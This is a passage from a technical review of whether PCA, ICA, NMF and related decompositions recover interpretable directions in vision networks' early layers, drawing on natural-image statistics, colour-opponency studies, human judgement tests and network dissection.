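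In conv2d0, W has 64 rows and 147 columns, so ICA can find only patterns that are linear combinations of the 64 filters. Many of these filters already resemble independent components of photographs, so if ICA kept all the available dimensions, it would probably return directions close to single filters, or one direction for each opposite-sign pair. Each direction would measure how much of one particular edge the image contains. Moving along it would change only the edge's strength and polarity, not its orientation.

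The sixth ICA component that Dey and colleagues describe fits this account, because dark/light edges become light/dark along it. Their first component, along which vertical edges become finer, doesn't fit, because no direction in the raw scores can track frequency regardless of polarity. The same is true of orientation. Rectification makes such tracking possible, but decompositions of image patches don't include it.

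Passi and colleagues applied PCA in a setting closer to conv2d0. Each layer of their network applies fixed wavelet filters (small striped patches much like Gabor filters), rectifies the outputs and then uses PCA to combine the channels. They preferred PCA to ICA partly because ICA's solution depends on its starting point, and partly because the wavelets already detect edges, which is what people usually want from ICA. The early layers responded to edges, orientations and colours. Passi and colleagues also asked people to match groups of images that strongly or weakly activated a channel in the final layer. People chose correctly 87% of the time, against 68% for an untrained network with the same design. PCA can therefore produce directions that people recognise once other filters have localised the input, though this test covered only the last of 11 layers.

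ICA may also need more data than PCA. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt studied artificial data with one non-Gaussian direction hidden among d dimensions and proved that FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find it. On ImageNet patches, which are far less Gaussian, about d² was enough. For 64 dimensions, d⁴ is about 17 million and d² is 4,096. For 16 dimensions, d⁴ is about 66,000. These figures leave out constant factors, but they suggest that the million activation vectors Dey and colleagues used were enough for 16 components.

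### How little the choice of axes improves coding

Many vision scientists explained oriented filters as efficient coding, because neighbouring pixels are largely redundant and oriented filters remove that redundancy. If this were the main reason for the filters, ICA should remove much more redundancy than PCA. Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, tried to settle the matter with the colour images that had given the largest estimate. They took about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels and measured the total statistical dependence between the coordinates under different transforms. Their baseline was whitening followed by a random rotation. The table gives the reduction in dependence, in bits per coordinate:

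| Transform | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, compared with pixels | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Extra reduction from PCA's axes | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Extra reduction from ICA's axes | 0.13 | 0.08 |

ICA's axes account for 3.2% of the total reduction in redundancy for colour patches and 2.4% for grey ones, compared with 1.5% and 1.1% for PCA's. Random whitening removed nearly all the redundancy that any linear method could remove, even though its filters had no regular structure and ICA's were clearly oriented and localised.

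PCA compressed better than ICA, needing up to one bit per coordinate less to reach the same reconstruction error. This advantage came from orthogonality in pixel space, not from what the components look like. When Eichhorn and colleagues rescaled the principal components to equal variance, those did about as badly as the whitened independent components.

They also tested the assumption that photographs are mixtures of independent sources. They shuffled each ICA coordinate separately among the patches, which destroys any dependence between coordinates, and then converted the shuffled data back to the random axes. The distributions along those axes became almost Gaussian, whereas the original ones had been much more sharply peaked. If the ICA coordinates had been independent, shuffling would not have changed these distributions.

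A much simpler model fitted the patches better than ICA. It assumes that the density of the whitened data depends only on distance from the centre, and it has two parameters, compared with 10,440 for ICA on colour patches. Relative to random whitening, the simpler model improved the fit by 0.28 bits per coordinate on colour patches and 0.29 on grey patches, while ICA improved it by 0.16 and 0.09. Distance from the centre is essentially the patch's contrast, so this result agrees with the earlier point that contrast makes ICA's coordinates large at the same time, whatever the rotation.

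The model is incomplete, because if all directions were alike, ICA would return different arbitrary axes every time. Instead, it reliably finds oriented filters in photographs. The structure that distinguishes these axes is consistent, but using it improves coding efficiency only slightly. ICA's directions could therefore be meaningful even though the gain is only 3%, but recognising them doesn't show that a network or a brain would benefit much from using them.

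### Cone responses and colour

For colour, PCA gives much clearer results. The human eye has three types of cone, responding mainly to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. According to Eichhorn and colleagues, Buchsbaum and Gottschalk showed in 1983 that PCA turns the three cone signals into a light/dark channel, a red/green channel and a blue/yellow channel. Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao found similar axes in 1998 in simulated cone responses to twelve images with a full spectrum at every pixel.

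Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, repeated this with 503 images from five collections, which gave about 226 million simulated cone responses. They excluded images with man-made objects, because people may have coloured those objects to suit human perception. PCA returned three axes:

- L + M + S, or overall lightness
- 2S − (L + M), which contrasts short wavelengths with the rest
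- L − M, which contrasts long wavelengths with medium ones

The second and third principal components are the cone-opponent axes that physiologists find in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus. PCA's axes are well defined here because the variances are far apart. The first component's variance is more than ten times the second's, and the ratio of the second to the third is even larger.

But the cone-opponent axes don't match the colours people describe as pure. Most people see some reds, greens, blues and yellows as unmixed, whereas orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. Vision scientists call the four pure colours the unique hues. Apart from red, they usually fall between the cone-opponent axes.

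To look for other directions, Belsten and colleagues rescaled the three principal components to equal variance. The lightness axis had an excess kurtosis of −0.6, slightly below that of a Gaussian, while the two colour axes had 4.3 and 27.0. Strong colours are therefore rare but much more common than a Gaussian would predict. The long tails also lie along particular directions and differ between opposite directions, so an axis with two equivalent ends fits the data poorly.

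They therefore used sparse coding with non-negative weights. For each colour x, the method finds weights sᵢ that minimise

½‖x − Σ sᵢaᵢ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ, with every sᵢ ≥ 0

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises total weight. Sparse coding then adjusts the directions aᵢ to lower the sum of these terms over the whole dataset. ICA can return at most three directions for three cone signals, but sparse coding can use more. Because its weights are non-negative, the two ends of an opponent pair can have separate directions.

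With six directions, the method found red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Red and green were not exactly opposite, and neither were blue and yellow, which is also true of the unique hues. The two directions in each pair were almost never active together. Models with four, five, seven and eight directions gave other sets. For example, the model with five had no separate green, and the model with eight added purple.

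Belsten and colleagues judged the match with the unique hues by eye. They don't give an error in degrees, because people differ in which hues they call pure and the angles depend on how the axes are scaled. They also singled out the six-direction model from five candidates partly because it matched. When they rotated its colour directions together, the loss rose for every rotation. This shows that training had found a good fit to the colours in the images, but any well-trained basis would be expected to pass this test, so it isn't separate evidence for the link to human perception.

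These results are for single pixels. ICA of colour patches, which also have spatial structure, gives Gabor-like filters with opponent colours. In 2004, Caywood, Willmore and Tolhurst applied ICA to simulated cone responses and compared the filters with V1 neurons. The spatial tuning was very similar, but the colour tuning resembled that of the neurons only after the researchers corrected for biases in the recordings and in the ICA analysis. Belsten and colleagues note that none of the earlier work on colour patches found directions aligned with the unique hues, possibly because it mixed colour statistics with spatial ones.

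Filters in conv2d0 take pixels as input and also mix colour with space, and both are reasons not to expect either set of axes there. When Belsten and colleagues replaced the sparse coding step with a weighted sum followed by rectification, which is what a convolutional neuron computes, the red and green units responded to some of the same colours. A layer's neurons could therefore point in exactly these six directions without keeping opposite colours apart.

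### Why first-layer filters agree across networks

Networks with different designs and training data learn similar first layers. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured this similarity with an energy profile. They projected every filter onto each principal component of the training patches and took the root mean square over filters, which measures how sensitive the layer is to each frequency. Profiles of networks trained from different random starting weights correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, and profiles of two architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. The trained profiles were almost uncorrelated with those of the initial random filters.

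Two results from Chowers and Weiss count against the idea that this profile is simply the best one for recognising objects. Deep networks performed almost as well on CIFAR-10 when the first layer kept its random initial filters. Networks trained on random labels, for which no features are useful in general, reached nearly the same profiles as networks trained on true labels (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96).

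Their explanation uses only pairwise statistics of the patches. For a simple linear network, they derived the sensitivity eᵢ to component i after t training steps of size η:

eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

Here λᵢ² is the patches' variance along that component. Early in training, the layer is most sensitive to the components with the most variance. As training continues, eᵢ approaches 1/λᵢ for more and more components, which is whitening. With a suitable t, the formula's profile correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of real networks, including ones trained on ImageNet. The derivation assumes that labels are uncorrelated with the individual components. When Chowers and Weiss constructed labels that broke this assumption, the true-label and random-label profiles no longer agreed.

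The formula also has a consequence for PCA on a layer's activations. The raw scores have a variance along component i that is proportional to eᵢ²λᵢ², or (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ)². For small steps this depends only on ηtλᵢ²:

| ηtλᵢ² | Patch variance (relative) | Filter sensitivity (relative) | Variance of raw scores (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
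| 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The first two patterns differ tenfold in variance in the photographs but have equal variance in the scores. If the filters as a group have the same principal components as the patches, as Maennel and colleagues proposed in 2020, PCA on the scores would clearly separate the patterns the layer passes on from those it suppresses, but PCA would have little basis for choosing axes among the patterns passed on. This could help explain why PCA's misses in the 2020 comparison followed no obvious rule. ICA depends less on differences in variance because it removes them.

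Real layers whiten only partly. In photographs, colour values 10 pixels apart have a correlation above 0.5. Chowers and Weiss found that learned filters reduce this to about 0.2, while full whitening would reduce it to zero. The calculation also leaves out the ReLU, but it still applies to signed differences such as h₊ − h₋ if the layer's filters come in exact opposite-sign pairs. The eigenvalues of conv2d0's covariance matrix would show directly how close the leading variances are.

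The energy profile can't explain why the filters look like edges, because it stays the same when an orthogonal matrix mixes the filters. A bank of full-patch stripes, a bank of Gabor filters and a bank of random whitening filters can all have the same profile. Pairwise statistics therefore explain which frequencies the layer passes on, but not the shapes of individual filters.

Higher-order image statistics probably influence which directions the first layer learns. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer scores while three networks trained on ImageNet. It stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Gabor filters appeared in AlexNet during the same period. The timing suggests that training favours non-Gaussian directions, as ICA does, but it doesn't show that the network benefits from the kurtosis itself.

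Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, give a reason to doubt that high kurtosis causes localised filters. They trained a single rectified neuron to tell apart inputs with short-range and long-range correlations, with no reward for sparsity. It learned a localised filter when each input value was close to either −1 or +1, which gives an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible. The filter stayed spread out for Gaussian inputs and for elliptical distributions, which look the same in every direction after whitening, even when their kurtosis was high. The contrast-only model that fitted photographs so well is elliptical, so the small departures from that model may produce localised filters. However, the inputs were artificial, and the theory covers only the early part of training.

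Networks also seem to learn amplitude statistics before phase statistics. Ricci, Merger and Goldt trained a two-layer classifier to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on versions in which the two classes had exchanged phases. At first, the exchange made no difference, so the network was using amplitudes alone. Later, its performance on the exchanged patches got worse, so it had begun to use phase. They also proved that learning phase information from whitened N-dimensional inputs takes about N³ samples. The uneven frequency spectrum of natural images can make this nearly linear in N, even when the spectrum doesn't help with the task.

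Networks agree more at the level of whole layers than of individual neurons. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) describes a layer's neurons as jointly filtering certain directions of the input. In this description, each neuron also sets one axis for the next layer, and these axes differ between training runs. First layers are the easiest to compare because they all take pixels as input. Any direction in a first layer's raw scores corresponds to one image filter, which is a weighted sum of the layer's own filters, so researchers could compare the directions ICA finds in two networks even if no neuron in one had a counterpart in the other.

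## Measurements on trained networks: tuning curves, variance, ablation and human judgement

Photographs can indicate which patterns a first layer is likely to learn, but not how a trained network responds. The 2020 comparison of PCA and ICA relied on its authors to recognise the attributes they expected. Other researchers have used measures that don't depend on an author's recognition: responses to controlled stimuli, the share of variance that a direction explains, the accuracy a network loses when that direction is removed, and the choices of people who don't know what to look for. Most of these results come from layers beyond the first.

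### Tuning curves from gratings and hues

Harris and colleagues tested spatial opponency in the same way as colour opponency, but with grey gratings of varying angle, frequency and phase instead of hues. They classed a neuron as double opponent if it passed both tests, and as non-opponent if its response moved in only one direction from the black-image baseline.

Tuning curves can correct a misleading picture of what a neuron responds to. One neuron studied by Harris and colleagues preferred blue but was not opponent, because its hue curve peaked at blue and stayed above the baseline all the way round the colour wheel. However, when they drew the gradient of the neuron's output with respect to each pixel, it looked like a centre of one colour with a surround of another, either red and blue or magenta and cyan, which suggests a colour contrast.

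Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 small networks in nine settings, mostly on CIFAR-10. Each network has two convolutional layers, the second with 1 to 32 channels, followed by up to four more. When the second layer was narrow, almost all its neurons were spatially and colour opponent, while those in the third layer were mostly non-opponent. This difference largely disappeared when the second layer was wider. On ImageNet, the pattern appeared only partly, and only in the narrowest networks, which classified just 5% to 20% of images correctly. InceptionV1's conv2d1 has 64 channels, twice as many as the widest second layer in the study, so these results give little reason to expect mostly opponent neurons there.

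Most of the colour-opponent neurons were also spatially opponent, so colour components in a layer like this would probably vary with spatial pattern too. This fits the earlier argument that some colour components in conv2d0 must depend on more than the colour of a flat patch.

Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the colour channels of the training images to find out where colour opponency comes from. Most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained, so the networks learn colour opponency from consistent colours in the images. Networks with random initial weights had no opponent neurons, but this control may be less informative because, if the biases start at zero, every neuron's baseline response to a black image is zero, and a rectified output cannot fall below that. A better control used random filter weights with the same mean and variance as trained ones. It produced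 some opponent neurons, but without the arrangement by layer found in trained networks.

### What a hue curve can show

For a first-layer neuron, the hue test comes down to three numbers. On a flat patch with colour values R, G and B, the score before the ReLU is

b + W_R·R + W_G·G + W_B·B

where b is the bias and each W is the sum of the filter's weights for one colour channel. Black gives b. A fully saturated hue has one channel at 1, one at 0 and the third somewhere in between, so it changes the score by a sum of W's with non-negative weights. The raw score therefore passes the opponency test exactly when the three sums include both a positive and a negative number. If their signs were random and independent, this would happen three times in four. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or component specialises in a colour contrast.

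The hue with the highest score can also be misleading. The score changes linearly between neighbouring extremes of the colour wheel (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta), so its maximum and minimum always fall on one of these six. For example, a component that measures orange minus blue, with sums of (1, 0.5, −1), scores 1.25 for orange, 1.5 for yellow and −1 for blue, so naming it by its maximum and minimum would give yellow/blue. The angle of the three sums in the chromatic plane doesn't have this problem.

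Harris and colleagues saw this effect of the pixel format when they shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees. The most common preferred colours moved to the red, green and blue extremes nearest to the shifted positions, rather than by exactly 90 degrees. A smaller group of neurons, which had preferred orange-red, shifted by exactly 90 degrees and came to prefer green. The preferences of this smaller group reflect the colours in the images, while those of the other neurons depend partly on how pixels encode colour. The main opponent axis in the original networks, green/magenta, resembles the green/purple contrast that both PCA and ICA found in InceptionV1, but the pixel format could favour this axis in both cases.

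### Tuning curves for components

Measuring the tuning curve of a PCA or ICA component doesn't require any new images. If aᵢ(θ) is the response of neuron i to a stimulus θ, mᵢ is its mean response and wᵢ is its measuring weight in the component, the component's coordinate is

s(θ) = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ(θ) − mᵢ)

A researcher can record every neuron's responses once and then calculate the tuning curves of any number of components, including random ones for comparison. For ICA, using the directions of action instead of the measuring weights could give the wrong curves.

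A component can be opponent even when none of the neurons it combines is opponent. Suppose one neuron computes red minus green and another computes green minus red, both with zero bias. After the ReLU, red gives (1, 0), green gives (0, 1) and black gives (0, 0). Neither neuron is opponent, because neither can fall below its response to black. The component with weights (0.71, −0.71) is opponent, because relative to black it rises by 0.71 for red and falls by 0.71 for green. Counting opponent neurons can therefore underestimate the opponency in a layer.

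The test uses black as its baseline. Grey lies at the centre of the chromatic plane, but using it as the baseline would make brightness look like colour. For example, a component that measures R + G + B gives 1.5 for mid-grey, 1 for red and 2 for yellow, so it looks opponent relative to grey. Every hue raises it relative to black, so the test correctly classes it as non-opponent.

A graded score would also be more useful than a yes-or-no test. One option is to take the component's largest rise and largest fall and divide the smaller by the larger. The red/green component scores 1. A component with channel sums of (1, 1, −0.1) also passes the yes-or-no test, but it scores 0.05 because it rises by 2 for yellow and falls by 0.1 for blue.

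Tuning curves for gratings would give the measures of single-component and joint recovery described earlier. They are the most direct evidence of whether a coordinate follows frequency, orientation or phase, but they can't show how much photographs vary along the component or whether later layers use it.

### Preferred patterns of an image-restoration network

Researchers can also derive a network's preferred patterns from its own calculations, without test stimuli. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) studied networks that clean up degraded photographs. The network they analysed in most detail removes blur and noise and has two hidden layers with eight filters each.

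They approximated the whole network with a matrix M that turns an input patch into an output patch. They fitted M to about 130,000 colour patches of 16 by 16 pixels (768 numbers each), and it captured about 94% of the energy in the network's responses to photographs. They then computed the eigenvectors of M, which are the patterns that the linearised network returns with only their strength changed.

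These eigenvectors were oscillating patterns that filled the patch. Their colours lay along three axes: light/dark, pink/green and yellow-orange/blue. The light/dark patterns came first in order of eigenvalue. They resemble the principal components of photographs, although Gomez-Villa and colleagues did not decompose the photographs' covariance matrix.

The resemblance follows from the task, as they explain by comparing the network with classical restoration filters. The case of noise alone is the simplest. If photographs have covariance matrix C and every pixel value has independent noise of variance σ², the best linear denoiser for centred data is

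M = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹

This matrix has the same eigenvectors as C. It multiplies a component with variance λ by λ/(λ + σ²), so components with high variance pass almost unchanged and those with low variance nearly vanish. A nearly linear network that learns to remove noise should therefore learn directions close to the principal axes of photographs. The stripes are no more surprising here than in image patches, because the network treats all positions alike. The colour axes are more informative, because treating positions alike doesn't determine them.

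These eigenvectors describe how the network maps an input image to an output image, not how its hidden neurons vary, so the results don't show what PCA would find in a convolutional layer's activations. An image classifier has no output image, and a layer such as conv2d0 turns 147 pixel values into 64 scores, so the layer's weight matrix isn't square and has no eigenvectors. The approach also works only when a network is nearly linear. For a 17-layer denoiser, the linear approximation accounted for only 40% of the response.

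### Variance explained by components and neurons

In their later paper on AlexNet, Dey and colleagues compared the shares of activation variance that principal components and single neurons explain. They reduced each ImageNet image to one activation vector per layer, this time using the scores before the ReLU. They then ranked the components and the neurons by variance and added up their shares.

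In fc1, the first fully connected layer after the convolutions, the first 42 components (1% of the total) explained 80% of the variance. It took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons, 68% of the layer's 4,096, to account for the same share. The variance is spread fairly evenly over the neurons, since it would take 3,277 of them to reach 80% if they all had the same variance.

Principal components explain at least as much variance as any other set of the same number of perpendicular directions, so only the size of the gap in this comparison is informative. It shows how strongly the neurons' responses are correlated, but not whether the components are meaningful.

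The count also exaggerates how many neurons a person would need to study, because it adds up the neurons' own variances and ignores how well one neuron predicts another. Suppose two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The first principal component explains 95% of their total variance. Either neuron alone has only 50% of that variance, but it explains 90.5% when we include what it predicts of the other neuron's activity.

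The gap should be smaller in a first layer, which has tens of filters rather than thousands. These filters also partly whiten photographs, which brings the leading variances closer together. Dey and colleagues plot the curves for every AlexNet layer, but the figure they single out is for fc1, which combines features from the whole image and so provides only weak evidence about edge filters.

The project page covers principal components and neurons but reports no results for ICA. At equal n, PCA and ICA explain the same total variance, but they can divide it differently among their components. When ICA's coordinates have variance 1, each component explains variance equal to the squared length of its direction of action, and these squared lengths add up to the variance that PCA retains. In the earlier example of two sources at 45 degrees, each ICA component explains 50% of the variance, while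 the principal components explain 85% and 15%. For conv2d0, measuring the variance explained by each ICA component would show whether the frequency component accounts for much of the layer's variation, as the definition of a tuning dimension requires.

### Accuracy after removing directions

A direction can have high variance without affecting the network's output. Dey and colleagues therefore removed components or neurons from AlexNet one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. This is evidence that later layers use at least some of the variation that the leading components describe.

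The comparison is uneven, however, because removing a principal component usually changes the activations more than removing a neuron. In fc1, 42 components account for 80% of the variance. The published counts imply that the top 42 neurons account for at most 38%, and possibly only about 1%. Plotting accuracy against the variance removed, instead of the number of directions removed, would show whether removing components reduces accuracy more than removing neurons with the same variance. Random directions with the same variance would be another useful control.

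Ablating a first-layer component, such as green/purple contrast, could show whether a classifier relies on it, but couldn't confirm that the component is labelled correctly. The first principal component of rectified activations may mostly measure contrast, and removing it could badly harm accuracy without providing evidence about orientation or frequency. The drop in accuracy would also apply only to that trained network. Chowers and Weiss found on CIFAR-10 that later layers can learn to work almost as well with random first-layer filters.

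Removing components one at a time could distinguish PCA from ICA, which removing all n at once could not do. If ICA isolates frequency in one direction and PCA spreads it over several, removing that one ICA component should reduce accuracy mainly on images that depend on fine detail.

### Ordered and shuffled images

The same AlexNet paper includes a test with 22 people. For each component or neuron, participants saw two rows of the same images, one ordered by position along the direction and the other randomly shuffled. They had to pick the row with a coherent transition from left to right, and guessing would be right half the time.

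In every AlexNet layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons, and the differences were largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2. This is the best human evidence that PCA can give readable directions near the input. The test improves on the 2020 procedure because each answer is right or wrong and participants don't have to recognise an expected attribute.

The images also came from a different procedure. Instead of optimising an image, Dey and colleagues searched for real image patches whose activation vectors were closest to each target point. This avoids artificial images, but it may favour directions with high variance. If a target differs from the mean activation vector only by a distance s along a direction, a patch's squared distance from it is

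(s − x)² + d²

where x is the patch's coordinate along the direction and d² collects its differences from the mean in every other direction. For a neuron with 1% of the layer's variance, d² is on average about 99 times the variance along the neuron's own axis. The search may then choose patches mainly because they are close to average in other respects, and the row may show little change. A leading principal component has a larger share of the variance, so its order should be easier to see. Participants could also be shown random directions with the same variance as the component, which would separate this effect from any special meaning of PCA's axes.

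Choosing the right row also doesn't show what changes along it. A row can look coherent when its stripes rotate and become finer at the same time, or when only contrast increases. The mixtures of frequency and angle that the 2020 study may have missed would therefore pass the test.

Using raw scores in the first layer adds a further limit, because no linear component of those scores can follow orientation regardless of polarity. Participants may find a component easy to order because an edge changes from light/dark to dark/light. Their ordering would then reflect phase, or a mixture of phase and orientation, but not orientation alone.

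### Similarity among the most activating images

An automated measure can replace human judges if it agrees with them well enough. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scores a direction by the average similarity between the five images that activate it most strongly. Its main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares images using the features of another trained network.

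They checked LPIPS against existing data in which people had judged single neurons. In the earlier layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, agreement reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then compared neurons with PCA, ICA, NMF, sparse autoencoders and K-means, which groups similar activation vectors and uses the centre of each group as a direction. K-means scored highest, with an average of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The units are arbitrary, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

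Klindt and colleagues tested a layer named "layer1", but it is about ten layers into the network. They also averaged each channel's activity over all positions in the image. On a regular grating, this removes almost all information about phase, because every position within the stripes contributes to the average. A direction could score well for responding to one colour or one texture, but the score couldn't show that a coordinate follows phase.

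The score also uses only one end of each direction. A principal component that runs from green to purple would be scored on its purple images alone, and an orderly change between the ends would not raise its score. The score therefore favours a single consistent pattern over an axis of variation. This helps K-means, because its directions point to groups of similar activation vectors, and images with similar activations in one network are likely to count as similar in another. Klindt and colleagues also found that K-means beat neurons in untrained networks, so learning can't account for all of its advantage.

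Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked people a similar question in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction learned with NMF, nine contrasting images, and two new ones, and chose the new image that matched the first nine. The neurons and directions came from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16.

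| Experiment | Network | Correct with NMF directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II, with a control for object category | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III, with the same control | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The control was necessary because participants in the first experiment could sometimes answer without finding the pattern. If all the activating images showed monkeys and the contrasting images didn't, choosing the monkey would be enough. In experiments II and III, Colin and colleagues picked contrasting images from the same or related categories, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

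Their results are more relevant to deep layers than to early ones. Accuracy with NMF directions rose with depth (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while accuracy with neurons showed no significant trend after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of learned directions was therefore smaller nearer the input. Colin and colleagues also looked for a direction related to each neuron, rather than a set of axes for the whole layer. They took each neuron's 300 most activating images, fitted ten NMF directions to the layer's activations on those images, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

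Colin and colleagues displayed each component as a pattern present in some images and absent from others, and people could recognise these patterns. This supports the earlier suspicion that the image procedure in the 2020 study, where NMF failed, was a poor test of NMF. However, people recognising a pattern in ResNet50 doesn't mean that NMF would recover frequency or orientation in conv2d0.

### Random rotations and the case for single neurons

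The strongest evidence for neurons as units of analysis comes from network dissection, which compares each neuron's activations with a large set of labelled images. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used 1,197 labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They counted the neuron as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union between these regions and the concept's labelled regions exceeded 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

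Zhou and colleagues give two possible explanations for why single neurons match concepts. Most directions in activation space might match concepts, in which case neurons aren't special, or training might align concepts with neurons in particular. A random rotation can distinguish between these explanations because it replaces every neuron with a mixture of all of them but keeps the same information, which a later layer could recover by reversing the rotation. In the first paper on network dissection, also from 2017, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that interpretability depends on the choice of axes, and that a rotation can destroy it without reducing a layer's ability to distinguish images.

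This is compatible with the finding that people read principal components more easily than neurons, because PCA, like ICA, uses the activations to determine how to combine neurons, and a random rotation doesn't. In a layer with 256 neurons, each neuron contributes on average 1/256 of a random direction's squared length. Even if a layer of 64 neurons had a perfect two-dimensional plane for orientation, only 3% of a random direction's squared length would lie in that plane on average. Most random directions therefore mix many unrelated responses.

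Klindt and colleagues compared arbitrary and fitted combinations of neurons within one layer, using a single measure. When they added the activity of two neurons, most pairs scored lower than the better neuron alone, though a good fraction scored higher. The K-means directions, which they fitted to the activations, scored higher than neurons on average. Therefore, even when a layer's neurons are clearer than most mixtures, some mixtures can be clearer than the neurons.

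Network dissection also measures something different from the ordering test. It gives a high score to a direction whose strongest activations pick out one named concept, whereas the ordering test measures whether there is a visible progression along the most important directions. A component with green at one end and purple at the other could pass the ordering test easily, but network dissection would score only its positive end. Zhou and colleagues score every neuron in a layer, so applying their method to components would include the many low-variance ones that the ordering test leaves out.

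The 80% drop was measured in conv5, where object detectors are common, so it's unclear how large the drop would be in a first layer. When people checked descriptions of AlexNet's neurons, they accepted 57 of the 96 in conv1 and 194 of the 256 in conv5. Network dissection labelled 36 conv1 neurons as colour and 19 as texture, but its label set has no categories for orientation, spatial frequency or phase. Two neurons that prefer stripes at different angles could get the same texture label, and they would count as one concept in the layer's score. A rotation that mixed their orientations might leave the score unchanged even though it had ruined both tuning curves.

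## How the number of components changes the result

A researcher has to choose the number of components, n, before running any of these methods. When n increases, PCA keeps its earlier components and adds new ones, while ICA and NMF recompute all of theirs.

### Nesting and refitting

PCA's solutions are nested, which means its first three components are the same whether n is 3 or 6. Each component captures as much as possible of the variance left over by the earlier ones, so adding more components doesn't change it. The images along a component don't depend on n either, as long as the other coordinates stay at zero.

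Unlike principal components, ICA components can all change when n changes. FastICA keeps the first n principal components and searches for a rotation of them, so each extra component enlarges the search space. The rotation has 3 angles when n is 3, 15 when n is 6, 120 when n is 16 and 2,016 when n is 64, and FastICA refits all of them for each n. A component stays the same only if its direction is still the best choice in the larger space. The order of ICA components is also arbitrary, so researchers have to match components across values of n by the similarity of their directions.

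NMF also relearns all its parts at each n. In the earlier example of two sources that act along 0° and 45°, the three methods return these directions:

| Method | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 22.5° | 22.5° and 112.5° |
| ICA | 22.5° | 0° and 45° |
| NMF | 22.5° | 0° and any angle from 45° to 90° |

The NMF row assumes that the sources have the same distribution, are never negative, and are each sometimes zero while the other is active. With one component, all three methods return the blend midway between the sources. With two, PCA keeps that blend as its first component, while ICA replaces it with the separate sources. NMF also drops the blend, but it can determine only one of the two directions.

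Adding components to ICA doesn't always help. For the rectified opposite-sign pair from earlier, with outputs h₊ and h₋, ICA with one component returns the leading principal component. This is the signed score h₊ − h₋, which follows an edge from one polarity to the other. With two components, ICA instead returns directions close to the single neurons, each detecting one polarity. The best number of components therefore depends on whether the researcher wants separate causes, as in the first example, or an axis along which an attribute changes, as in the second.

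### What three, six and sixteen components can show

In the synthetic filter bank, Dey and colleagues found the same attributes with three components as with six, for every method. For PCA, this agreement is partly guaranteed because the components are nested, meaning that the first three are the same in both runs. Using six components could therefore add attributes but not remove any. The six-component run shows that none of the fourth to sixth components looked like angle. The appendix has one set of images for both PCA settings but separate sets for the two ICA settings, as expected from nesting.

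Agreement between the runs is less automatic for ICA, because the six-component run could have lost an attribute that the three-component run found. It didn't, but the matching ticks may come from different components. Dey and colleagues don't report the angles between the two runs' directions, so we can't tell whether ICA found one stable frequency direction or two different ones that look alike.

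The researchers tested InceptionV1 only with 16 components, a quarter of the 64 channels in each layer, and don't explain the choice. They avoided decompositions based on deep learning because they wanted a method that isn't sensitive to its settings. PCA largely fits that description, but with ICA, changing the number of components can change every component. Since they tried only 16, their results don't show whether ICA would still find all seven attributes with 8 or 32 components.

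Counting ticks at several values of n wouldn't settle this either, because the chance of an accidental match rises with n. The table extends the earlier estimate for 16 components, again assuming that a meaningless component resembles a given attribute 10% or 2% of the time:

| Components | 10% rate | 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 6 | 47% | 11% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 73% |

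The number of attributes found would rise with the number of components, n, even for random axes, so each n needs its own comparison with random rotations. At two minutes per component, one viewer could label the PCA and ICA components for both layers at n = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 in about 13 hours. This estimate excludes the random rotations. It counts PCA's 64 components only once per layer, because the smaller PCA sets are subsets of the largest.

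### Merging and splitting in brain imaging

Researchers in brain imaging have tested the effect of n on ICA directly. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner records a signal related to blood flow in thousands of small volumes, called voxels, every few seconds. The usual form of ICA treats each time point as a variable and each voxel as an observation, so time points correspond to the neurons of a layer, and voxels to image positions. The components are maps of areas whose signals rise and fall together, called brain networks in this field.

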